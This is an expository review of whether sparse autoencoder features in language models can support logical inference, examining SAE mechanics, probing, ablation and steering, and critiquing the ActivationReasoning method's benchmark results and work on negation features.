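# Can sparse autoencoder features support logical reasoning? The tests and what they show

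## Sparse autoencoders, and what logical inference asks of their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units. Researchers call these units features, and many match something recognisable, such as words that begin with W. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of the method on language models, whose raw activity is nearly unreadable. Many studies have followed, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138.

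Logical reasoning requires more than a list of the concepts in a text. It also requires knowing who has which property, which claims are asserted and which are denied, and what follows from what. Finding one feature that means "violinist" and another that means "musician" therefore doesn't show that a program could reason with them, or that the model already does. These requirements make logical inference a demanding test of what information SAE features contain.

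### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds something to this vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the running sum, called the residual stream, to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, each activation has 512 numbers.

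Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so each number usually doesn't stand for just one thing. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

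Sharing works as long as few concepts occur at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case. A single number stores two concepts, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A decoder that takes positive values for the first concept and negative values for the second is wrong only when both occur together, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither occurs. If each concept occurs independently with probability p, both occur with probability p², which is tiny for rare concepts.

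Inference strains this scheme because it requires several concepts at once. The overlaps are much milder in a real model than in a one-dimensional toy model, so features may still work in combination, but the strain is a reason to test them that way.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. In lightly simplified notation, the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline is:

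z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The list z is usually far longer than x; the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations of GPT-4, has 16 million features. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

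L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input. Neither term specifies which concepts the features should represent.

An example with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. The features are music, (1, 0); law, (−0.5, 0.87); and sport, (−0.5, −0.87). Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues discuss and that also appears in trained toy models. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and all offsets are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature value and adds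 the results.

| What the activation contains | Activation | Dot products (music, law, sport) | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Music at 2, law at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With music alone, the ReLU sets the unwanted negative overlaps to zero and the reconstruction is exact. When some law is added (a copyright dispute over a song, perhaps), the overlap with music cancels the law signal, so the law feature stays at zero even though the activation has changed. Other encoder weights could handle this pair correctly, but they would then fail on law and sport, because the three directions add up to zero. When all three concepts are equally strong, they cancel out before the activation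 reaches the SAE, yet the reconstruction error is still zero. A low error therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the concepts, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues make about SAEs in general.

The penalty also pulls feature values below their proper size during training. With λ = 0.1, the exact code for music alone gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Lowering the music feature to 1.95 gives a slightly smaller loss, 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. One remedy is the Top-K rule, which keeps the k largest feature values, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, long before anyone used it on language models. Its drawback is that k is fixed, so a crowded sentence gets no more features than a plain one. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns thresholds below which features stay at zero.

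Every SAE variant loses some of the information in the model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore leave out part of what the model relies on, and that part could include an inference.

### Where the labels come from

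After training, a feature has an index number but no description. Cunningham and colleagues described theirs with an automatic procedure from earlier work on neurons. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature fires, writes a short description, and then uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other samples. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features of one of their dictionaries, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description at all.

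A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored well. That description covers every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't, and it omits the negation, which matters for logic. A label is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on new text that includes near misses.

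### The logic the tests rely on

A single argument is enough to introduce the terms: *Every violinist is a musician. Mira is a violinist. So Mira is a musician.*

A proposition is a statement that is true or false, such as "Mira is a violinist." A feature's label usually looks like the word "violinist" alone, which is not a proposition, so researchers have to decide when the feature counts as a claim. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) treats the proposition as true when the feature's activation is above a threshold.

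The negation of a proposition is true exactly when the proposition is false. A conjunction, such as "Mira is a violinist and Mira is in debt", is true only if both parts are true. An implication, such as "if Mira is a violinist, then Mira is a musician", is false only if she is a violinist and not a musician. "Every violinist is a musician" amounts to one such implication for each person.

An argument as a whole is valid if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The premises need not actually be true, so "Every violinist is a plumber; Mira is a violinist; so Mira is a plumber" is valid. "Every violinist is a musician; Mira is a musician; so Mira is a violinist" is invalid, since Mira may play the drums instead. This invalid argument uses the same words as the valid argument "Every violinist is a musician; Mira is a violinist; so Mira is a musician", so a feature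 that responds only to vocabulary will respond to both alike.

Forward chaining is a simple way for a program to draw conclusions from a set of facts and a set of rules. The program finds a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until no rule yields a new fact, a state called a fixed point. Suppose the facts are that Mira is a violinist and that Mira is in debt, and the rules are that violinists are musicians, that musicians are artists, and that artists who are in debt give lessons. The program adds that Mira is a musician, then that she is an artist, and then, from the conjunction of being an artist and being in debt, that she gives lessons. It has then reached a fixed point. Each such step is called a "hop" in benchmarks, so this is a three-hop problem.

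The program has failed to derive that Mira is a pilot, which is different from deriving that she is not one. Some systems treat whatever they cannot derive as false, and anyone who reads propositions off features has to choose whether to treat an inactive feature the same way. An inactive "pilot" feature may mean that the text says she is not a pilot, that it never mentions pilots, or that the encoder lost the concept, as it lost law in the table above.

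### What features would have to provide

We can use the violinist argument to work out what features would need in order to support inference. The list below is drawn from that example and is only meant to organize the tests. No published standard prescribes it, and someone else might divide it differently.

1. The same response to different wordings. "Mira plays the violin for a living" should switch on the same proposition as "Mira is a violinist". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ask for this in their definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which must stay stable when a paraphrase leaves the logical content alone.
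2. A difference between asserted and denied. "Mira is not a violinist" contains the word "violinist", and a feature tied to the word will fire anyway.
3. A general concept that stays on for its specific cases. If the "violinist" feature fires and the "musician" feature falls silent, a program that reads features will miss a musician who is plainly there. The literature calls this absorption: the specific feature has taken over the work of the general one.
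4. Binding, the representation of which property belongs to whom. "Mira is a violinist and Jonas is a pilot" mentions exactly the same people and professions as "Jonas is a violinist and Mira is a pilot". A bare list of concepts cannot tell the two apart.
5. New combinations. No training text pairs every name with every profession, and inference has to work for the missing pairs too.
6. Causal use by the model. A feature could meet every other demand on the list and still be a bystander, something an observer can read while the model computes its answer by another route.

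### Three different claims

Some claims about features and logic need only part of the list. One is that an outside program can reason with the features, another is that single features represent the model's own reasoning, and a third is that the links between features (the influence of one feature's value on the next) reproduce that reasoning. Each could be true while the others are false.

Suppose a program reads off a "violinist" feature, applies the rule that violinists are musicians, and prints the right conclusion. The program can reason with the features, but a person wrote the rule, and the model may never have drawn the inference. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that usefulness in a classifier or controller does not necessarily establish what the original model computed. Such a program does not need the last item on the list, causal use by the model.

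A feature might fire exactly when the model reasons from a class to one of its members, whatever the class. Such a feature would represent a good step in the model's own reasoning, but a program could do little with it, because it wouldn't indicate whether the conclusion is about musicians or mammals. It also wouldn't show how the model gets from premises to conclusion, which requires knowing the links between features.

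The links between features could be right even if no single feature looks like reasoning. The inference might be spread over two hundred features, each uninteresting or unintelligible alone, whose joint effects match the model's computation. A faithful map of the links may also show that the model does not reason at all. If the model answers "musician" only because that word often appears near "violinist", the map will show word association, which does not help a program that needs valid steps. Work on links often uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate the output of one part of the model from its input. A transcoder can approximate that output well and still compute it by different steps.

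Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. At the lowest level, some decoder recovers information about a concept from the activations. At the highest, a feature-based account correctly predicts the model's behavior in altered situations that the account was not fitted to. They add that the levels describe what evidence a claim needs, and that one level need not imply the next.

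### Why the tests use controlled rules

Logical inference is hard to identify when a model processes ordinary prose. If a model is given a newspaper report about a violinist and then calls her a musician, it may have applied a rule, or the two words may have often appeared together in its training data. The report doesn't list its premises, so nobody can say what the intermediate steps should have been.

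With controlled rules, the experimenter writes the premises and can compute the right answer and every intermediate step by forward chaining. The experimenter can then check whether a feature for "musician" appears when the derivation needs it, as well as whether the final answer is correct. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, by paraphrasing a rule to change only its wording, or by adding "not" or swapping premise and conclusion to change the logic while keeping nearly all the words. Invented nouns ("every dax is a blicket") keep the model from relying on what it has read about real ones. A stress test varies wording, logical structure and combination separately to show which of them a feature responds to.

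However, the model may not follow the puzzle's known steps to reach the answer. It may skip a step or exploit a regularity that the puzzle's author overlooked. Results on narrow puzzles also don't show how features behave on messier text.

### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property from a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts the sum into a probability. If a probe correctly predicts whether Mira is a violinist on sentences it wasn't trained on, then the activation contains that information in a form that is easy to read, but the model may not use it.

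A probe's poor performance does not show that a concept is absent. In the toy case of two concepts stored in one number, the best linear decoder accounts for only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are, while a decoder with a ReLU is nearly perfect. Probes are also a useful baseline. If the aim is only to detect a known property, an SAE feature should be compared with a probe trained on the raw activations with the same labelled data, since the probe may be enough without an SAE.

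Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a feature. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation x, giving x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ its direction, and observes how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature for apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the model's score for a following "s", as one would expect if the model uses the feature to continue words like "let's". The subtraction needs to start from the real activation, because if the researcher feeds in the SAE's reconstruction without the feature, the change in output also reflects everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct.

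A clear effect shows that, on these inputs, the output depended on what the researcher removed. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because models often have redundant ways to reach the same answer. Removing a feature that the model normally uses may change nothing because another feature compensates.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation: x′ = x + αdᵢ, where α is the strength. If the output changes as the label predicts, the direction can influence the model, but the test shows this only for a model whose activation has been altered. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait", which is common in written-out reasoning. Turning it up can make the model write "wait" more often and change the style of what follows, but neither change shows that the feature represents reflection or second thoughts.

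An edit can change the answer as expected and still mislead us about how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 finding about a direction made of two parts, one that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carried the signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changed by a route the model did not use before the edit. A claim about the model's own mechanism therefore also needs tests of the intermediate steps, with edits that keep features close to the values they take on real text.

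## Deduction with features as propositions: ActivationReasoning

ActivationReasoning (AR) treats SAE features as logical propositions. It identifies concepts from a language model's SAE features, uses them as inputs to an ordinary logic program, and feeds the program's conclusion back into the model so that the model outputs it. Helff and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs that other groups had trained.

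Llama alone performs at chance on five-step deductions, but with AR it gets 95% of them right. Because the logic program does the deducing, the 95% does not directly measure Llama's own ability to deduce.

### One problem from start to finish

PrOntoQA, a benchmark that Saparov and He introduced in 2023, consists of true-or-false puzzles about invented creatures. One puzzle that Helff and colleagues print has 25 premises, including "Each lempus is a vumpus" and "Every numpus is fast". According to the last two premises, Alex is a dumpus and a lempus, and the model has to judge the statement "Alex is not fast". The statement is true, because a lempus is a vumpus, a vumpus is a shumpus, a shumpus is an impus, an impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. This deduction takes five hops, and most of the other premises are distractions.

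An unaided model receives all of this as text. Under AR, the logic program receives the premises as rules, such as lempus → vumpus and zumpus → ¬fast, where ¬ means "not". The facts about Alex also become rules (alex → lempus). The language model receives only the question, so AR only has to read from the activations that the question is about Alex and being fast.

ActivationReasoning needs features that stand for "Alex" and "fast". Helff and colleagues set aside 500 puzzles to find them. They label every token in the word "fast", then compute each feature's average value on those tokens and on all other tokens. The simplest option is to keep the single feature with the largest gap between the two averages. Another is to combine several features with large gaps in a weighted average, which helps when each feature captures only a fragment of the concept. The most elaborate option is a small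 decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values. A tree can express conditions such as "a slur is present and the passage is not educational", which no weighted average can. A person can also assign a feature by hand if its meaning is clear. The puzzle experiments all use the weighted average.

Each concept also needs a threshold, above which AR counts it as present. AR picks the threshold τ that maximises balanced accuracy on the labelled tokens:

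balanced accuracy = ½ (share of "fast" tokens at or above τ + share of other tokens below τ)

Plain accuracy would be misleading because very few tokens belong to "fast". A threshold so high that no token passed it would classify nearly every token correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

Suppose a concept has two features, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their values on some token are 20 and 10. The concept's score is the weighted sum, 16. With a threshold of 14, which Helff and colleagues set by hand in one of their Gemma runs, the score exceeds the threshold by 2. AR stores this excess in an activation matrix that has a row for each concept and a column for each token, with zero wherever a score falls short. A second version averages the scores over the whole text, which suits concepts like sarcasm that no single word conveys. In the logic program, any positive entry counts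 as a true proposition, regardless of its size.

The program then derives lempus and dumpus from alex and keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows. By then it has derived that Alex is orange, snowy, shy, mean, transparent, wooden and floral, along with ¬fast. Helff and colleagues do not explain how the program registers the "not" in the question itself, which it needs to choose between "True" and "False".

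The last stage is steering. AR takes an SAE direction d associated with the word "True", which Helff and colleagues chose by hand, and adds it to the model's activation h. For a single direction, their formula comes to:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ d / ‖d‖

The added vector is α times as long as the activation. For Llama on PrOntoQA, α is 0.5, which is already a large change. For Gemma on another benchmark, ProverQA, α is 10. A vector ten times as long as the activation leaves little of the model's own state, so the model does little more than output the program's answer.

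### The benchmarks and the scores

Helff and colleagues built their second benchmark, Rail2Country. Each problem describes a train of three cars whose colours, in order, match one of 15 national flags. For example, blue, yellow and red mean Romania. The descriptions also include irrelevant details such as roofs, axles and cargo. One version names every colour, while the other replaces some of the names with similes such as "like a tomato" or "like a banana". The test set has 300 trains in each version.

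ProverQA (Qi et al., 2025) contains problems that a language model wrote in more natural English. Each problem gives facts and rules, for example that a cat named Snuggles is a good tracker and that good trackers help their owners. The task is to decide whether a statement such as "Snuggles does not help her owner" is true, false or uncertain.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers. "Written reasoning" means that the instruction-tuned version of the model answered each question four times, writing out its steps each time, and the most common answer was used.

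| System | PrOntoQA, 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops | Rail2Country, named colours | Rail2Country, similes | ProverQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 51 | 50 | 41 | 30 | 44 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with AR | 95 | 96 | 95 | 75 | 63 | 93 | 91 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning | 92 | 83 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49 | 48 | 48 | 35 | 26 | 39 | 30 | 26 |
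| Gemma-2-9B with AR | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 94 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, written reasoning | 97 | 77 | 60 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 67 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 96 | 67 | 62 | 68 | 33 | 75 | 59 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 91 | 78 | 74 | 61 | 45 | 75 | 69 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 74 | 66 | 83 | 69 | 81 | 65 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 84 | 60 | 66 | 59 | 44 |

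On PrOntoQA, AR's accuracy stays flat as the reasoning chain gets longer, while every other system's falls unless it started at chance. AR also has the best scores on ProverQA by a wide margin. On Rail2Country, however, Llama with written reasoning beats Llama with AR by about 17 points on named colours and 21 on similes. The written-reasoning runs appear only in an appendix, where Helff and colleagues note that they used far more tokens, roughly 11 million against 2,000 for AR. The comparison systems date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how current systems would do.

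### The solver does the deducing

In the Alex puzzle, the language model's input includes none of the premises, so its activations can't contain an inference from lempus to vumpus.

This explains why the accuracy stays flat. Whether a question takes one hop or five, AR has to recognise a name and a property in a short sentence. The extra steps happen in a program that doesn't make mistakes. If each hop were instead a separate inference by features that succeeded 95% of the time, five hops in a row would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). So the 95% measures how well AR identifies the starting facts and gets the model to print the result, not whether features can carry out a deduction.

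Helff and colleagues varied AR's settings on PrOntoQA with Gemma, and the results support the same conclusion. At every hop length, accuracy is between 93% and 94% with α at 0.4, but only between 32% and 35% with α at 0.2 or 0.6. The lower scores are worse than guessing, presumably because a badly steered model often prints neither "True" nor "False". Under every setting they tried, the scores for one, three and five hops stayed within three points of each other.

 

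Helff and colleagues conclude from these runs that AR is stable across a broad range of settings, which seems too strong. Keeping five features per concept instead of seven cuts one-hop accuracy from 94% to 59%, and looking at three features per token instead of two cuts it to 66%. They describe a separate validation set for Rail2Country but none for PrOntoQA, so it is unclear which puzzles they used to choose the settings that worked.

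ProverQA's natural English matters less than one might expect, for a similar reason. The logic program receives the context in formal notation, including facts such as good_tracker(Snuggles), so AR never has to interpret the varied wording of the premises. Helff and colleagues also built the concept detectors from all the propositions in the dataset, which means the test contains no unfamiliar ones. They don't explain the drop to about 70% on the hard problems. Simple forward chaining may be too weak for some of them, since it can't by itself infer B from "A or B" and "not A".

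In Rail2Country, the rule for France is blue ∧ white ∧ red and the rule for the Netherlands is red ∧ white ∧ blue, where ∧ means "and". These are logically the same condition, because order doesn't matter in a conjunction. Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria also share a condition. AR with Gemma still gets nearly all the French and Dutch trains right. Since the features show only which colours occur, the outside program must also be recovering the order of the cars, presumably from the token positions in the activation matrix.

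### Colours that the text never names

Rail2Country's similes are a better test of features, since AR has to detect a concept that the text doesn't name. Helff and colleagues measured detection separately from the final answer here. When the text names a colour, plain SAE features detect it 95% of the time in Llama and 75% in Gemma, and AR reaches 100% in both. When the text uses a simile, plain SAE features detect none of the colours, while AR detects 93% in Llama and 91% in Gemma.

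AR uses the same SAE as the plain method, so the information must have been there already, spread over features that the plain method overlooks. A phrase like "painted like a tomato" activates features for the fruit and the comparison, but activates those for the colour only weakly. In these runs, AR keeps up to 50 active features per token, compared with only a handful on PrOntoQA, and combines two or three features per colour. In Llama it also uses a low threshold of 1.45. These settings mean that a weak activation for red can still count. Helff and colleagues didn't test the changes one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

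The choice of features may also have helped. Helff and colleagues first used AR to look for colour features in training trains with named colours, then made the final selection on validation trains. They list only ten similes. If the validation and test trains used the same ten, the selected features were already known to respond to tomatoes and cherries, and the jump from 0% to 93% overstates how well AR would handle a new simile, such as a car painted like a fire engine.

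AR gets a whole train wrong if it misses one colour, so its error rate per train is higher than its error rate per colour. If AR must find all three colours, finds each with probability p, and misses them independently, it gets a train right with probability p³. Gemma's 86% on the simile version would then imply a p of about 95%.

The real errors are less evenly spread than that. Gemma with AR detects nine of the ten similes every time, but detects "like a banana" only 12% of the time. If a third of the yellow cars are compared to bananas and the rest to sunflowers or lemons, it should classify about 71% of the trains with a yellow car correctly. It scores 70% for Romania, 75% for Belgium and 70% for Spain, the three flags with yellow in their rules.

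Missed colours do not explain all the errors. Mongolia's flag is red, blue and red, and Gemma with AR detects every red simile, yet it gets only 20% of Mongolian trains right. Llama with AR detects every named colour, but it classifies only 74.7% of the trains with named colours correctly and none of the Austrian ones, where Llama alone scores 25%. Something goes wrong after the colours are detected, perhaps in the steering, or perhaps because the detectors also report colours that aren't there.

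### Detecting harmful text

The fourth benchmark, BeaverTails (Ji et al., 2023), covers 14 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, terrorism and privacy violations. Each category has only one rule, such as terrorism → unsafe, so the benchmark tests little besides concept detection. The score is the balanced accuracy of inferring "unsafe".

Helff and colleagues ran this test only on Llama, with about 3,700 training examples. Plain SAE features average 57.9%, against 50% for guessing. AR reaches 73.4% with one feature per concept, 79.2% with several, and 83.0% with decision trees. Trees help most where a category has no obvious feature. For terrorism, a single feature scores 52.2% and a tree scores 86.0%. Scores for misinformation stay close to 50% with one feature or several, and reach only 62.0% with a tree. Helff and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having no features that match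 misinformation well.

A decision tree trained on thousands of labelled examples is a supervised classifier, so some of the gain from 57.9% to 83.0% must come from the labels. How much is unknown, because there is no comparison with a classifier trained on the raw activations with the same labels.

### The controls that would isolate the SAE

One could test what the SAE contributes by keeping the logic program and rules fixed and changing only the source of the starting facts. The obvious replacement is a linear probe, which could learn "red" or "fast" from the same labelled tokens and supply facts to the same solver. If the probe did as well as the SAE features, AR's results would show only that activations contain these concepts, which nobody doubts, and that a solver can chain rules.

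Another replacement is the language model's own translation of the question into logical notation, which the solver could use without any access to activations. The Alex question doesn't require even that, because a program that searches the text for the words "Alex" and "fast" would find both every time. That search would fail on "like a tomato", so the similes are the more interesting case.

Printing the solver's conclusion directly would also be useful. The program has already derived "True" before the steering begins, so sending the answer back through the model can only lose accuracy. Comparing the accuracy of the printed conclusions with that of the steered model's answers would show how much is lost.

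The appendices contain none of these runs. In the closest one, Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models the same rules that AR receives, written as a Python dictionary. The models stayed at chance on PrOntoQA, between 48% and 51%, and Gemma scored 34% on the hard ProverQA problems. This rules out the explanation that AR wins just because it gets tidier premises. But the models still had to chain the rules themselves, so the run compares a language model with a solver and doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution. Helff and colleagues also moved AR to SAEs at two nearby layers of Gemma and got 93.7% and 93.3% on the named colours. This shows that the exact layer matters little, but both runs still used an SAE.

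### SAE features against plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with plain probes, though without a logic program. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence entails another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, taking its activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probe was a logistic regression classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between the two classes, which is nearly the rule AR uses to choose features. They compared it with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

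Trying many versions of a method and reporting only the best can make it look better than it is, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of ordinary probes with one that also included SAE probes. For each task, they picked the best method in each toolkit on validation data, then scored it on test data. Adding SAE probes made the average score slightly worse. They had expected SAEs to help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, but found no improvement in those cases. When compared directly, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets.

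AR reads every token, so results from the last token alone may not be a fair test of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, on 60 of the datasets. The SAE win rate rose to 19.6% when the ordinary probes still read only the last token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also read the whole text.

One of their failures involves the same SAE that AR uses for Gemma. A feature for the phrase "living room" separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The feature depended heavily on English wording, although it had looked like a feature for a kind of room. Plain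 features have the same trouble with "like a tomato". On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts in language or style, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

Some results favour SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that responded to bad grammar. It classified sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabelled correctly considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. They also cite work by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE probes outperformed other probes on safety datasets, though only probes that read one token. They call their own study one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs, and add that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

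A more recent comparison had a similar result. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained classifiers to identify parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. The classifier using SAE features was right 88% of the time, and the one using raw activations 92%. They value SAEs for localisation and don't claim that they make better probes. Using only 498 of about 130,000 features worked nearly as well as using the full set. But those features also often fired on the wrong parts of speech, so a program that treated each one as a proposition would get many false alarms.

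These studies make it likely that a probe would do about as well as AR on the similes and the safety categories, though they don't test AR itself. A probe can't improve on AR's detection of named colours, which is already perfect.

SAE features exist before anyone has labelled an example, which is an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. A person can browse the features and pick one by hand, or find a concept that nobody thought to look for. AR makes little use of this advantage because it starts from a list of known concepts and labelled tokens. Helff and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

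### The limits that Helff and colleagues acknowledge

Helff and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in AR. SAE features can have more than one meaning, depend too much on context, or miss abstract ideas, and users of a ready-made SAE have little control over which concepts it contains. People have to supply the rules, fully or in part. The logic handles only propositions that are true or false, although the activation matrix contains graded values that a probabilistic solver could use. Helff and colleagues have not tested AR on open-ended reasoning or on tasks that need a lot of outside knowledge. They suggest that language models could propose rules to be checked against data.

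ActivationReasoning responds to the weaknesses of SAEs by arguing that AR doesn't depend on SAEs. Any method that extracts interpretable concepts from activations could replace the SAE, and a better one would improve AR without further changes. This is a reasonable defence of AR as engineering, but it also makes AR's scores weak evidence about SAEs in particular. If the detector is replaceable, high accuracy with an SAE doesn't show that the task needed one.

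## Negation: telling a denied statement from an asserted one

ActivationReasoning adds a fact to its logic program when a concept's score passes a threshold. This works for "The door is red", but the program has no obvious way to record that the door is not red. Feature values in a standard SAE are zero or positive, so the feature for red can't turn negative to mark a denial, and the word "red" in "The door is not red" may switch the feature on.

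### Three meanings of zero

Like the inactive "pilot" feature in the Mira example, an inactive "red" feature can mean that red was denied, not mentioned or not detected. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes measuring detection failures through a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it. This measurement is useful because examining only the texts that activate a "harmful request" feature does not reveal the harmful requests it misses.

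Suppose a puzzle says that red doors are locked and doors that are not red are unlocked. Two solvers must judge the statement "The door is unlocked" as true, false or uncertain, the three answers that ProverQA allows. The feature values in the table are invented, and any value above 5 counts as "the door is red". One solver treats a missing feature as false, and the other treats it as unknown.

| Text | Value of the "red" feature | Correct answer | Solver that treats missing as false | Solver that treats missing as unknown |
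|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is red. | 8 | False | False | False |
| The door is not red. | 7 | True | False | False |
| The door is heavy. | 0 | Uncertain | True | Uncertain |
| The door is the colour of a tomato. | 0 | False | True | Uncertain |

The solver that treats missing features as false gets one of four answers right. It never returns "uncertain", and its mistakes can spread, because a door wrongly listed as unlocked will trigger any rule about unlocked doors. The more cautious solver gets two right, but it can never return "true", since no value of the feature counts as a denial. Both get "The door is not red" wrong because the feature for red is active, and they need a separate signal for the denial to fix this.

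A feature for "not" would help a solver only if it also had a way to determine what the "not" applies to. "The door is red but not heavy" and "The door is heavy but not red" could activate the same features for "red", "heavy" and "not". A program could use token order to attach each "not" to the next property, but this would fail on "The door is not only red but heavy", which asserts both properties.

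Some newer SAEs allow features to take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". An abstract on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which a standard SAE has to store as two features. But an opposite is different from a negation. Pressure that is not too high may be normal, so a solver that read the negative value as "not too high" would confuse normal pressure with pressure that is too low.

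### Negation features in a large model

Some studies have looked for features that represent negation itself. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, an abstract in the ICLR 2026 programme, Tariq, Cong and colleagues describe a two-stage search. They first gave GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, synthetic tasks that involved extracting logical information, and its accuracy was close to random. They concluded that the model doesn't encode formal logical abstractions and relies on which words are present, regardless of their arrangement.

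They then tested the much larger Gemma-2-27B on sentences with invented words, to rule out help from background knowledge. They identified a small set of SAE features at layer 10 that they call the causal locus of negation.

Their strongest evidence for the causal claim is that they could invert the model's "logical state" by intervening. The abstract gives no success rate and no comparison with interventions on random features. They also report that ablating features in early layers weakened later representations by about 40%. This supports a link between earlier and later features but doesn't show how much the model's answers changed.

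Tariq and colleagues also found that the layer-10 features respond to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", which suggests that they don't simply detect the word "not". They could still be tracking negative wording in general. Double negation would be a good test, because "The dax never fails to glow" contains two negative expressions but asserts that the dax glows. A feature for negative wording should fire strongly on this sentence, whereas a feature for denial should not respond to it as it does to "The dax does not glow". The abstract doesn't mention such a test.

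Labels can't settle the question either. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists one at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that is automatically labeled "not, no, never, cannot" and another at the same layer described more narrowly as firing on words like "not", "don't" and "isn't". Neither is known to be among the features that Tariq and colleagues used. GPT-2 Small also has a feature that Neuronpedia labels "phrases indicating negation or contradiction", even though the model did no better than guessing on Tariq and colleagues' logical tasks.

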